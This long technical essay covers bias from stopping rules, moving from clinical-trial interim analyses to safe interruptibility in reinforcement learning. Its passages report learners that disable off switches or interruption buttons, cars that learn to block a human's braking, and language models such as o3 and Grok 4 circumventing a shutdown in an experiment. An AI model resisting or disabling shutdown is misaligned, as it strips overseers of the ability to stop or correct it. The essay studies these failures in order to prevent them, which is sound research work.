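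*On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials with an interim analysis* (Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig, 2025) traces this method for trials to Emerson and Fleming. One advantage of the method is that it can be used without knowing about looks that would have come later.

Removing the bias can make the estimate worse when the overseer looks early. If the overseer also looks after toss 1, the only estimate that is unbiased for every possible coin is the result of the first toss alone. That estimate is 0 for a run that stopped there and 1 for every run that went on, including one that then failed twice. On a fair coin, its typical error (root mean square) is 0.50, compared with 0.41 for the plain average, even with its bias included.

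Trial statisticians have therefore proposed several compromises. Whitehead's adjustment estimates the unconditional bias and subtracts it. Krotka and colleagues describe this as a balanced choice when bias and overall error matter equally. Troendle and Yu's adjustment estimates and subtracts the conditional bias instead. A *median-unbiased* estimate is designed to be too high as often as it is too low over many repetitions of the trial.

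Asikanius and colleagues compare these on a fictional cancer trial that stopped at its first look, with 66 percent of the planned data. The outcome is a hazard ratio. A hazard ratio of 0.61 means that patients on the new drug got worse or died at 61 percent of the rate in the other group.

| Method | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.61 | 0.44 to 0.84 |
| Median-unbiased | 0.61 | 0.44 to 0.84 |
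| Adjusted for unconditional bias | 0.62 | 0.44 to 0.84 |
| Adjusted for conditional bias | 0.78 | 0.45 to 0.98 |
| Repeated confidence interval | – | 0.41 to 0.92 |

The choice between the two kinds of bias decides whether the drug appears to cut the rate by 38 percent or by 22 percent.

The median-unbiased method doesn't change the estimate when a trial stops for benefit at the first look. The method ranks results first by when the trial stopped, so any trial that stopped for benefit at the first look counts as more extreme than any trial that continued. Trials that stopped at the first look are ranked among themselves in the ordinary way, so they keep their ordinary estimates. The method corrects only the estimates from trials that continued. This gets the overall median right but leaves the estimates with the largest conditional bias uncorrected.

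Asikanius and colleagues note that the conditional adjustment reduces the bias in those trials but doesn't remove it. Its estimates also vary more, and its intervals are somewhat ad hoc and may cover the true value less often than they should. It can even produce an estimate in the direction of harm in a trial that stopped for benefit. The researchers would hesitate to put it on a drug label, and they tend to prefer the median-unbiased estimate because its interval and p-value come from the same ranking as the estimate itself.

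*Repeated confidence intervals* widen the interval without changing the point estimate. The interval at each look uses that look's strict significance level, so that there is a 95 percent probability that every interval in the trial contains the true value. A committee can therefore quote one while the trial is still running, or after deciding to continue past a threshold. In the fictional trial, overall survival had not yet crossed its threshold. The ordinary interval for its hazard ratio, 0.47 to 0.96, excludes 1 and so suggests that the drug prolongs life. The repeated interval, 0.39 to 1.16, includes 1 and so doesn't suggest this. (The paper prints the survival threshold as 0.006, but the interval fits a value near 0.003, which the spending function also gives at half the data.) Any single repeated interval is wider than 95 percent coverage requires, so it contains the true value more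 often than stated.

A rule for stopping one drug can also bias the estimated effect of another. Krotka and colleagues study trials in which a second drug joins partway through and shares a control group with the first. A standard analysis of the second drug includes control patients from before it joined, but only if the first drug is still in the trial, because the analysis needs that drug's patients to measure any drift over time. Whether the first drug is still in the trial depends on how those same early control patients fared. In one case, each group has 100 patients per period, the first drug has no effect, and the trial drops it if it looks no better than control. When the first drug stays in, the estimate of the second drug's effect is too high by about a fifth of a standard error on average. Krotka and colleagues propose an adjustment similar to Whitehead's, which substantially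 reduced the bias in their simulations.

### What regulators ask for

Under the E20 draft, sponsors should specify the number and timing of interim looks and the anticipated stopping rule before the trial starts. A trial that stops early for benefit needs enough patients and follow-up to judge safety, which may rule out interim looks altogether for some treatments. Under the FDA text, estimates of the main result should have "limited to no bias", and sponsors should plan adjusted estimates and intervals in advance. These principles also apply to Bayesian trials, regardless of whether their designers accept the Stopping Rule Principle.

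Asikanius and colleagues report that trials commonly publish unadjusted results, although regulators have encouraged adjustment for years, and that there is no agreed method for adjusting them. This is partly because the guidance doesn't specify which bias to adjust for. In the cancer example, a sponsor could satisfy the regulators' request by reporting either 0.62 or 0.78.

E20 was still a draft in mid-2026. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes it, endorsed the draft for consultation on 25 June 2025. Eglovitch's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (2026) reports that drug companies and European industry groups then objected to having to justify an adaptive design, arguing that a conventional design takes less effort to defend. The council's assembly adopted only one final guideline in June 2026, an annex on good clinical practice, according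 to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). The assembly was due to meet again in mid-November. RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* cites the council's 19 November announcement that it had adopted a guideline on the stability testing of medicines.

### Looks without a schedule

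If an overseer watches a learner continuously with no planned end, there is no share $t$ to put into a spending function. Two related tools, e-values and confidence sequences, allow any number of looks at any time.

An *e-value* is a score that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The easiest way to build one is as a gambler's capital in a game that is fair under the hypothesis. Suppose a developer says that a learner fails on at most 10 percent of its runs. An overseer starts with a capital of 1, doubles it after each failure and multiplies it by 8/9 after each success. If the failure rate is exactly 10 percent, the expected multiplier is

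$$0.1\times 2+0.9\times\tfrac89=1,$$

and at lower failure rates it is below 1. In a game like this, the chance of *ever* reaching 20 times the starting capital is at most 1 in 20, however long the game goes on. The overseer can therefore check after every run, reject the developer's figure once the capital reaches 20, and be wrong at most 5 percent of the time. Ten failures in the first 43 runs would be enough. If the true failure rate is 20 percent, it takes around 70 runs on average.

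The 20-to-1 rule is an example of this, because the Bayesian's odds in that case are an e-value. De Heide and Grünwald found that Bayesians and frequentists agree on that rule.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, built so that all of them contain the true value at once with 95 percent probability. It collects, at each moment, every value that a test of this kind has not yet rejected. For normal measurements with a standard deviation of 1, one version is

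$$\bar x_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{2(n\tau^2+1)}{n^2\tau^2}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{n\tau^2+1}}{0.05}}\,,$$

where $\bar x_n$ is the average of the first $n$ measurements and $\tau^2$ is a constant that sets where the sequence is tightest. With $\tau^2=0.08$ that is near $n=100$, where the interval is ±0.304. An ordinary interval for a sample fixed at 100 is ±0.196. The last of five O'Brien–Fleming looks gives a repeated interval of ±0.204, and the last of five Pocock looks ±0.241. So unlimited looking costs about 55 percent in width, and it would take some 240 measurements to get back to ±0.196. The penalty grows slowly with the sample: at 10,000 measurements the interval is ±0.036 against ±0.020.

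In return, the guarantee holds under some ways of stopping that invalidate other methods. Because it covers all the intervals together, it holds however someone picks the moment to stop, even if they go back to an earlier one after seeing what came next. An overseer who ends a run just before a failure enters the record is going back by one toss, so a confidence sequence for that single run remains valid. It stops being valid if the learner joins many such runs into one record, because the failures are then missing from the middle. The average at the centre of a confidence sequence is also still biased, although the interval is wide enough to include the true value.

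### Planning an overseer's looks

An overseer usually stops a learner for doing badly, which corresponds to stopping a trial for futility. E20 recommends that futility rules be nonbinding, meaning that a committee may ignore them. Stopping a poor trial can only remove chances to declare success, so it can't raise the rate of false positives, but it still biases the estimate downward. The overseer also risks a different kind of false alarm, stopping a learner that is up to standard, and an error budget can limit that risk directly.

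An overseer who checks each run once, at the halfway point, can bias the results of a learner that performs exactly to standard. If the overseer stops a run whenever its average so far is at least 1.96 standard errors below the standard, 2.5 percent of runs end early, and the mean of the runs' averages is too low by 0.041 of a full run's standard error. With the O'Brien–Fleming threshold of 2.80, only 0.26 percent of runs end early and the bias is 0.006. Either bias would be negligible in a trial, which takes place once. But averaging a thousand runs reduces a learner's chance error to about 0.03 of a single run's and leaves the bias unchanged, so only the 1.96 threshold's bias is then larger than the chance error.

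The budget makes sense for stops that respond to poor results, but not for emergencies. An overseer shouldn't wait for 4.56 standard errors of evidence before stopping a robot that is about to hit a wall, and would do well to log emergency stops separately, with the reason. Strictness also makes the few runs that do stop more misleading, as in the two-look trial, so a learner that gives them special weight could end up worse off.

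The thresholds also assume that the true value stays the same from one look to the next. A drug's effect stays roughly constant, but as a learner improves, its early failures become less informative about what it can do now.

Adjusted estimates carry over only if the learner knows the rule, including the looks at which nothing happened. Suppose three tosses in the coin game give a success and then two failures. The unbiased estimate of the success rate is 1/3 if nobody was looking, 1/2 if the overseer looked after toss 2, and 1 if the overseer looked after tosses 1 and 2. The overseer did nothing visible in any of these cases, so they look identical in a log that records only interventions.

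## Mathematical results on agents interrupted while they learn

The corrections that trial statisticians use require a known stopping rule, but a learner rarely has access to its overseer's rule. Orseau and Armstrong instead ask which learners would end up with the right policy for the task under any rule the overseer might follow, which removes the need to specify the rule or correct for it.

### The definition of safe interruptibility

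Their model of an intervention has three parts. The *interruption function* $I$ looks at the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1, the strength of the request to interrupt. It might be 1 when a sensor detects a cliff edge or an operator presses a button, and 0 otherwise. The *interruption policy* $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ picks the learner's actions during the interruption, such as stepping back from the edge. The third part is a cap, $\theta_t$, on the probability that a request takes effect at step $t$. If $\pi$ is the learner's own policy, the probability that it carries out action $a$ is

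$$\theta_t I\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a)+(1-\theta_t I)\,\pi(a).$$

With a cap of 0.9, the learner obeys nine button presses in ten. Orseau and Armstrong include the cap because a learner that always obeyed at the cliff edge might never discover what its other actions there lead to. The cap may start low, but it has to approach 1 over time.

Suppose an overseer has interrupted a learner many times and then stops for good. From then on, the learner's own policy will collect at most as much reward as the best possible policy would from the same position. The learner is *safely interruptible* if the difference shrinks to zero as experience grows. This must hold for every interruption function and every interruption policy, with the probability of interruption kept under some cap that rises to 1. A weaker version requires only that the average difference over time shrink to zero.

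The standard of comparison is therefore the task without interruptions, which is the task the warehouse owners had in mind. The definition matters only if the learner keeps learning while in use. Otherwise, developers could train it undisturbed and let people interrupt it afterwards.

Policy documents use "interruptibility" differently. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it means that human operators can halt an AI agent, change its course or undo its actions whenever they need to, and that the agent cannot interfere with the controls. A system could meet that standard and still learn biased estimates from every interruption.

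### The term that lets interruptions in

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem using a task with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action $b$ earns 0.9 and leaves the learner where it is, while action $a$ earns 1 and leads to the second state. Action $a$ earns 1 there too, but an interruption forces the learner to take $b$, which earns 0.

Without interruptions, always taking $a$ is worth $1+0.5+0.25+\dots=2$, and staying in the first state with $b$ is worth $0.9\times2=1.8$. Suppose the overseer asks for an interruption whenever the learner is in the second state, with a cap of at least 0.5. Taking $a$ is then worth at most

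$$1+0.5\times\big[(1-\theta)\times1+\theta\times0\big]+(0.25+0.125+\dots)\;\le\;1+0.25+0.5=1.75,$$

even if every step after the second earns the full reward. A learner that maximises the reward it actually receives therefore settles for 1.8. It never enters the second state again, so nobody interrupts it again. If the overseer leaves for good, the learner still collects 1.8 when it could have 2.

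Sarsa behaves like this and Q-learning does not. Their updates move the estimate for the last action towards different targets:

| Method | Target | Average target under interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ | the same |
| Sarsa | $r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$, with $a'$ the action carried out | $r+\gamma\big[\theta I\,Q(s',\text{forced action})+(1-\theta I)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$ |

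The last entry leaves out random exploration, which fades over time. Interruptions enter through the term $\theta I\,Q(s',\text{forced action})$. If whatever follows the second state is worth 2, action $a$ in that state is worth $1+0.5\times2=2$ and the forced $b$ is worth $0+0.5\times2=1$. For the first step, Q-learning's target is $1+0.5\times2=2$, while Sarsa's average target with a cap of 0.5 is $1+0.5\times(0.5\times2+0.5\times1)=1.75$.

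*Safe Sarsa* removes the term with a small change to the update. When the overseer forces an action, the learner carries it out but updates using an action drawn from its own policy. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not, even in the weaker sense. The proofs assume a finite number of states and a learner that keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state, can get from any state to any other, and tries every action in every state infinitely often.

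Orseau and Armstrong go beyond such small tasks and prove the weaker version for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No one could build this agent, but it is a counterexample to the common worry that a highly intelligent agent would inevitably resist interruption.

### How fast the cap can rise

The last assumption, about trying every action, is the reason for the cap. In the worst case, the overseer requests an interruption on every visit to a state and always forces the same action. The learner then tries a different, poor-looking action only if the request fails (probability $1-\theta$), the learner explores (probability $\varepsilon$), and it picks that action from the $m$ available.

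Orseau and Armstrong let both probabilities fall with the number of visits $n$, as $\varepsilon=c/\sqrt n$ and $1-\theta=c'/\sqrt n$. The chance of trying the neglected action on visit $n$ is then $cc'/(mn)$. The sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without limit, so the learner tries the action infinitely often. If the cap rose faster, with $1-\theta=1/n$, the chance would fall as $1/n^{1.5}$, which sums to only about 2.6 over all visits. With two actions, the learner would explore the neglected one about 1.3 times on average, however long it ran. A misleading first result could then never be corrected.

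The table compares the two schedules for two actions, with both constants equal to 1.

| Visits | Slow cap | Requests ignored | Tries of neglected action | Fast cap | Requests ignored | Tries of neglected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 19 | 2.6 | 0.99 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 199 | 4.9 | 0.9999 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 1,999 | 7.2 | 0.999999 | 14 | 1.3 |

The slow schedule satisfies the theorem, but the theorem describes only the limit and doesn't bound the bias after any finite time. In this worst case, over a million visits, the learner tries the neglected action about seven times and ignores about two thousand requests to stop. If the action's reward has a standard deviation of 1, the average of seven tries has a standard error of 0.38, almost twice the 0.2 at stake in the two-state example.

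Orseau and Armstrong give a second schedule, $1-c'/\log t$, which depends only on the total number of steps $t$. With $c'=1$ and natural logarithms, it reaches 0.90 after about 22,000 steps and 0.99 after about $10^{43}$. They leave open whether the cap could rise faster while preserving some guarantee.

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, object that developers would have to find the right schedule by experiment. That seems too harsh, since the formulas come with a proof, although it doesn't show how to choose the constants. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) offer a better defence in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where they point out that these slow rates are for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that a faster rise may be enough in practice.

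### The objective decides

An on-policy learner can ignore interruptions, just as Q-learning, an off-policy learner, does. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that the on-policy algorithm Safe Sarsa ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, is therefore wrong to explain the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa by the fact that Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy.

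Langlois and Everitt work with *modified-action Markov decision processes*. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task, with states, actions, rewards and rules for how actions change the state. They add a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. This function can represent an overseer, but also a faulty motor or damage to the learner.

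What a learner does about such modifications depends on the equation that its algorithm solves. All the usual equations lead to the same policy when nothing modifies the actions, and they come apart when something does:

- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn more. They maximise the reward actually received, so they account for every modification and have an incentive to avoid the costly ones.
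- Q-learning solves an equation in which $P_A$ does not appear. It finds the best policy for the task without modifications.
- Safe Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, also finds that policy, because it evaluates the actions the learner would have chosen.
- Ordinary Sarsa, or Empirical Sarsa, accounts for modifications of later actions but not of the action it is about to take. Its equations sometimes have no solution at all.

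Langlois and Everitt trained all four on two gridworlds adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In the off-switch world, the route to the goal crosses a square where a supervisor has a 50 percent chance of interrupting the learner, which leaves it stuck for the rest of the run. The learner can prevent this by first pressing a button that disables the switch. In the whisky world, a bottle stands on the direct route. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterward a random action, usually one that leads away from the goal, replaces the learner's choice 90 percent of the time.

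| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

A good learner would leave both the switch and the whisky alone, and none of the four did. In both worlds something overrides the learner's choices, and an algorithm either takes overrides into account or it doesn't. Nothing in the equations separates a supervisor from a bottle of whisky. (The result for Virtual Sarsa and the switch is a little shaky. Its probability of disabling the switch rose again late in training, which Langlois and Everitt put down to a fixed learning rate.)

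The designer can separate the two cases by choosing which action the learner records. If the log for the whisky world contains the action the learner chose instead of the one that took place, the stumbling becomes part of how the world responds, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the bottle. This works only when the modification depends on the learner's choice in the current state and not, for instance, on an inspection of its whole policy. A person also has to decide in advance which overrides the learner should learn from.

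A Q-learning agent can still learn to prevent interruptions if it is trained on the wrong record of them. Riedl and Harrison trained a Q-learning robot that earned 10 points for each step on a goal square and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere, in trials of 1,000 steps. A simulated human occasionally pressed a button, and remote control then moved the robot away in a random direction. The robot learned to walk to the button, disable it and return to the goal, scoring 9,945 of a possible 9,967 points. A robot trained without interruptions left the button alone and scored only 5,655 once the interruptions began.

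This is probably only an apparent counterexample to Orseau and Armstrong's theorem. The robot apparently recorded the remote control as unexplained changes of position rather than as its own actions, so the lost points lowered its estimate of the value of staying on the goal square. Riedl and Harrison's remedy is to feed the robot simulated sensor data during the interruption, showing it still at the goal collecting points. With this data, the robot left the button alone and recorded the full 9,967 points, despite spending 263 steps away from the goal.

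### Several learners at once

El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars get more reward for arriving sooner and lose a little for following too closely. Adam sometimes takes the wheel and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car is never interrupted itself, but it learns to tailgate because that prevents the interruptions of Adam's car. Adam can then no longer brake when there is snow on the road.

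Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't apply to this case, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other does. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that the learners still try everything infinitely often and that each update be independent of the cap $\theta$, given the current state, actions and estimates.

Q-learners meet both conditions, under a suitable cap, if each sees what all the others do and keeps an estimate for every combination of actions. The number of estimates grows quickly as agents are added. With ten cars and five actions each, every car would need almost ten million estimates for each state.

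Learners that track only their own actions fail the second condition. Suppose two of them each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a reward of 1 if they match. The second learner prefers 1 and explores 10 percent of the time, so it plays 0 on 5 percent of steps, and the first learner earns 0.05 on average by playing 0. If an overseer tries to force the second learner to play 1 at every step, and a cap of 0.9 limits how often this succeeds, that average drops to 0.005. The first learner cannot detect that an interruption caused the drop.

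El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this problem can be solved if, at every step, each learner receives a signal showing whether any of them was interrupted, and drops the step from its data if so. Deleting data can introduce bias, but it is harmless here because the outcome of a step depends only on the state and everyone's actions, not on what caused those actions. The guarantee is still weaker than the one for a single learner, because a group can often settle into several stable patterns, and interruptions may influence which one it ends up in.

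These proofs also assume that the agent keeps separate estimates in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a neural network, which estimates many states at once, may fit too closely to the states that interruptions push the agent into.

### Corrections a learner ought to learn from

Safe interruptibility keeps a learner unbiased about the task its reward function defines, even when that function contains mistakes. Suppose the designers of a delivery robot forgot to penalise it for crossing a flower bed, and a gardener turns it back every time it tries. A safely interruptible robot would learn nothing from the gardener. It would still rate the route across the flowers as the best one, and would take it whenever the gardener was away.

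Even if the reward function correctly gives a large penalty for falling off a cliff, Q-learning learns about the penalty only by falling, so it learns from the requests to stop that the cap lets it ignore. Under the slow schedule, it ignores about 19 of the first 100 requests. The theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also assume that the learner can always get back to where it was, and a robot at the bottom of a cliff may not be able to. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover irreversible accidents, although preventing them is among the best reasons to interrupt.

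Work on *shields*, programs that block unsafe actions, gives some evidence that intervention can impair learning. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learners trained with a shield but without feedback about the blocked actions failed to learn the safety rules. When the researchers removed the shield, these learners performed clearly worse than learners trained without one and broke the rules more often. A negative reward for each blocked action improved the shielded learners' performance during training.

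If a learner credits a blocked action with the reward that its safe replacement earned, the unsafe action looks as good as the safe one. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), unsafe actions can then remain part of the best policy, and the shield that blocks them has to stay on permanently. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how learning can stall when a safety filter turns many different proposed actions into the same executed one, because they all produce the same result and no proposal looks better than another. With a penalty that grows as the proposal gets further from what the filter allows, the learner can again tell which proposals are better.

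Penalties like these teach the learner to avoid interventions, the behaviour that safe interruptibility was meant to prevent. Avoiding the gardener is fine if the learner goes around the flower bed but bad if it locks the garden gate, and the reward alone doesn't distinguish the two.

One solution is to have people judge the behaviour separately. In *Parenting* (2019), a learner in an off-switch gridworld much like the one above learned from a person's preferences between short clips of behaviour rather than from a reward for reaching the goal. The person would never prefer a clip in which the learner disabled the switch. After 50 questions, the learner's policy did not involve disabling the switch in any of 100 repetitions. This works as long as the person recognises the evasion, which is easy on a small grid.

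### Policy gradients and language models

Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether their approach extends to methods that adjust the policy directly. The main family of these is *policy-gradient* methods, which developers also use to train language models. After a run with total reward $R$, the learner shifts its policy in the direction

$$\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\times R,$$

which makes the actions of high-reward runs more likely relative to those of low-reward runs. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists these methods as not safely interruptible, though sometimes fixable. An appendix to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) notes that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, behaves differently from the other four algorithms, and leaves the explanation to future work.

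Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, study a walking robot with a recovery program that takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. If the learner treats the program's actions as its own, the update is biased. They prove that the bias disappears if the learner drops the program's steps from the gradient sum, a technique called *masking*, and keeps the total reward $R$ unchanged. This works because the program's choices do not depend on the learner's parameters, so they contribute nothing to the gradient.

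But the masked update is unbiased for the reward *with* takeovers. In the two-state example, suppose the overseer interrupts on every visit to the second state. Going there is then worth at most 1.5, compared with 1.8 for staying away. Masking removes the forced action from the sum, but its zero reward is still part of $R$, so the update pushes the learner away from the second state, as Sarsa's does.

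Whether this is a fault depends on whether the overseer will still be there later. Daneshmand and colleagues leave their recovery program on after training, so the reward with takeovers is the one they want. They also bound how much this reward differs from the reward without takeovers, and the difference shrinks as the safe region grows. In a simulation of a four-legged robot whose recovery program often failed, the full method reached the success threshold in all ten training runs, and a version without masking reached it in two.

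Language models write text in small pieces called tokens, and each token counts as an action. During training, other programs often insert text partway through, such as web search results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends masking every token the model did not write. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that without the mask, unexpected text from the environment causes large spikes in update size.

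The limit described for the walking robot applies here too. If a person stops a model halfway through a job and the run scores zero, masking the person's message doesn't remove the zero, so training still makes the model less likely to write whatever came before the stop. Not every method uses masking. In *Guided-RLVR* (2026), a controller steers the model towards particular tokens while it works on a problem, and the full method trains on those positions as if the model had acted alone. The full method did better than a masked version. In both versions, everything after a steered token follows from text the model might not have produced unaided, and neither version corrects for this.

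There is evidence that language models sometimes resist shutdown, but we can learn little from it about interruptions during training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. While working through a list of maths problems, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut them down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

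Thorstad finds most of this unsurprising, since the models had instructions to finish the list and no indication that the shutdown served any other purpose. A team at DeepMind removed the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. The experiment did not vary how often the models were interrupted while learning, so it can't show whether interruptions taught them to resist. The same is true of an earlier finding by Perez and colleagues, cited in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown.

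### Interruptions the learner knows about

Orseau and Armstrong's other open question concerns interruptions announced in advance, such as a nightly shutdown at 2 a.m. A learner that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again would pick up a heavy box at 1:59, a minute before the shutdown. They suspect this case needs a completely different solution.

Later work has studied how AI systems handle interruptions after training. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested language models that ran out of time or received new information while still reasoning. Models that did well on undisturbed problems did not necessarily do well when interrupted, and the recurring failures included "panic" and "self-doubt".

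Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones that remember recent observations because they cannot see all the surrounding traffic. The theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a learner that sees its full state and so needs no such memory. While a pilot or safety system is flying the drone, the drone's memory fills with the results of manoeuvres it did not choose. After the drone regained control, its risk of collision was higher than without the interruption. Conrad and colleagues gave the drone's policy information about the interruption. Their best design had 74 percent fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard policy, and flew just as well when nobody interrupted it.

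## Mathematical results on deleting or reweighting interrupted runs

An overseer's interruptions need not affect what Q-learning learns, because it learns from one step at a time and a forced action corrupts only its own step. Many other learners score each run by its total reward, which a single forced action can change. For these learners, the two obvious fixes are to delete the interrupted runs or to give extra weight to the runs that show what would have happened without the overseer.

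### Deleting interrupted runs

El Mhamdi and colleagues cite an example by Armstrong in which deleting interrupted runs makes a learner choose the wrong action. Action $b$ leads to an average reward of 1/2 one step later, so with a discount factor $\gamma$ it is worth $\gamma/2$. After action $a$, half the runs go on to a reward of 2/3 and the other half reach a bad state and earn nothing, so $a$ is worth $\gamma/3$ and $b$ is better.

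If an overseer interrupts every run that reaches the bad state and the program deletes those runs, only the good runs of $a$ remain, and the estimate for $a$ rises to $2\gamma/3$. The learner then switches to $a$ and loses a third of its reward. Half of its runs are now interrupted, whereas none were before.

This can happen even if the overseer misses some bad runs. If the overseer interrupts a share $q$ of the bad runs, the surviving runs of $a$ average $(2/3)/(2-q)$ before discounting, which is above 1/2 when $q$ exceeds 2/3. The learner can then still visit every state any number of times, but more experience doesn't correct the mistake.

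Deleting only the interrupted steps, as El Mhamdi and colleagues do, is safer as long as the interruptions don't depend on where a step leads. In Armstrong's example, if a program dropped only the forced step out of the bad state, half the runs in the log would still reach that state, and a learner that bootstraps would value $a$ correctly, provided it had the right value for the bad state. But if the program also drops the step into the bad state, that state disappears from the data and the estimate for $a$ goes back up to $2\gamma/3$.

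Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, prove a similar result for records that break off early. Step-by-step value estimates converge to the truth if the recorded past explains the breaks, but they can be biased if a break depends on the reward or state it hides. In their simulation, runs lasted up to ten steps and were more likely to break off after a high reward. With 500 runs, the average error was −0.028 when the breaks depended on the last recorded reward and −0.598 when they depended on the next, unseen one. Doubling the number of runs did not reduce the second error, which was −0.614. It did reduce the random error, so the 95 percent confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value and contained the true value 82 percent of the time, down from 90.

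The estimates in that simulation were too low because the good outcomes were missing, whereas in the coin game the overseer kept failures out of the record.

### Weighting runs

*Importance weighting* gives each run the weight

$$w=\prod_k \frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\rho(a_k\mid s_k)},$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's own policy and $\rho$ is the behaviour actually carried out, including the overseer's part in it. Runs that the overseer made rarer count for more, and runs that the overseer made more common count for less.

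In *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, Armstrong studies a task with one real choice, between an action that earns −1 and one that earns −3. The learner's policy picks each half the time, so its true value is −2. The overseer forces the −3 action with probability $\theta$.

When $\theta=0.8$, the learner chooses freely in a fifth of the runs, so one run in ten earns −1, and the plain average is −2.8. A run that earns −1 gets a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$, and a run that earns −3 gets $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$. In ten typical runs, the single −1 has a weight of 5 and the nine −3s have a combined weight of 5, so the weighted average is −2.

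The learner can divide the weighted total of the rewards either by the number of runs (*ordinary* importance sampling) or by the sum of the weights (*weighted* importance sampling). Both methods need the overseer to leave some chance of every action the learner's policy might take. Lecture slides from McGill University (2022) call this condition *coverage*.

### How rare free choices can become

Safe interruptibility requires that the learner eventually obey almost every request to stop, so its chance of acting freely has to shrink. Armstrong shows that both versions of importance weighting converge to the true values if the chance in run $n$ falls as $1/\log n$, independently at each state, but that both can fail if it falls as $1/(n\log n)$, even though every possible run keeps recurring forever.

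| In the −1 or −3 task | $1/\log n$ | $1/(n\log n)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a free choice in run 1,000 | 14% | 0.014% |
| Weight of a −1 in run 1,000 | 6.9 | 6,908 |
| Expected −1s in runs 2 to 1,000 | about 90 | 1.4 |
| Expected −1s from there to run 1,000,000 | about 39,000 | 0.35 |

To see how the faster schedule fails, suppose the first 999 runs all earned −3. Each has a weight of about 0.5, so the ordinary estimate is −1.5 and the weighted one is −3. In run 1,000 the learner happens to choose freely and earns −1. That run has a weight of 6,908, while the weights of all the earlier runs total about 500. The ordinary estimate drops to −8.4, and the weighted one rises to −1.13.

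More runs of −3 then slowly dilute the outlier. Both estimates reach the true value of −2 at around run 13,800, then drift back towards −1.5 and −3 until another free run shifts them again. With the slower schedule, a −1 in run 1,000 is one of about 90 and has less than 1 percent of the total weight.

Q-learning's guarantee holds with much rarer free choices, even when the chance of trying a neglected action falls as $1/n$. Armstrong notes that importance weighting can also fail at this rate. The result of an action in a given state doesn't depend on who chose it, so Q-learning can count every try equally and doesn't need huge weights.

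Long runs cause problems even if the intervention rate never changes, because the weights multiply from step to step. In another of Armstrong's examples, the learner earns 1 each time it completes a loop, which it does with probability $p$ if there are no interventions. The overseer leaves it alone with probability $q$ each time. If $q$ is no larger than $p$, the weighted reward has infinite variance. With $p=0.9$, this happens when the overseer steps in at least 10 percent of the time. The estimate still converges, but the usual standard error no longer indicates how far off it might be.

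### Interventions that depend on each other

All of this assumes that the overseer decides independently at each state whether to intervene. In an appendix, Armstrong drops that assumption and shows that the estimates can then be wrong at a fixed, moderate intervention rate.

A learner passes through two states, and its own policy would earn 1 in each, for a total of 2. In every run, the overseer interrupts in exactly one of the two states, choosing each half the time. Checked separately, each state goes uninterrupted in half the runs, but no run is uninterrupted in both, so the learner never sees a total of 2. Every run contains a forced action that the learner's own policy would never take, so the correct weight for every run is zero.

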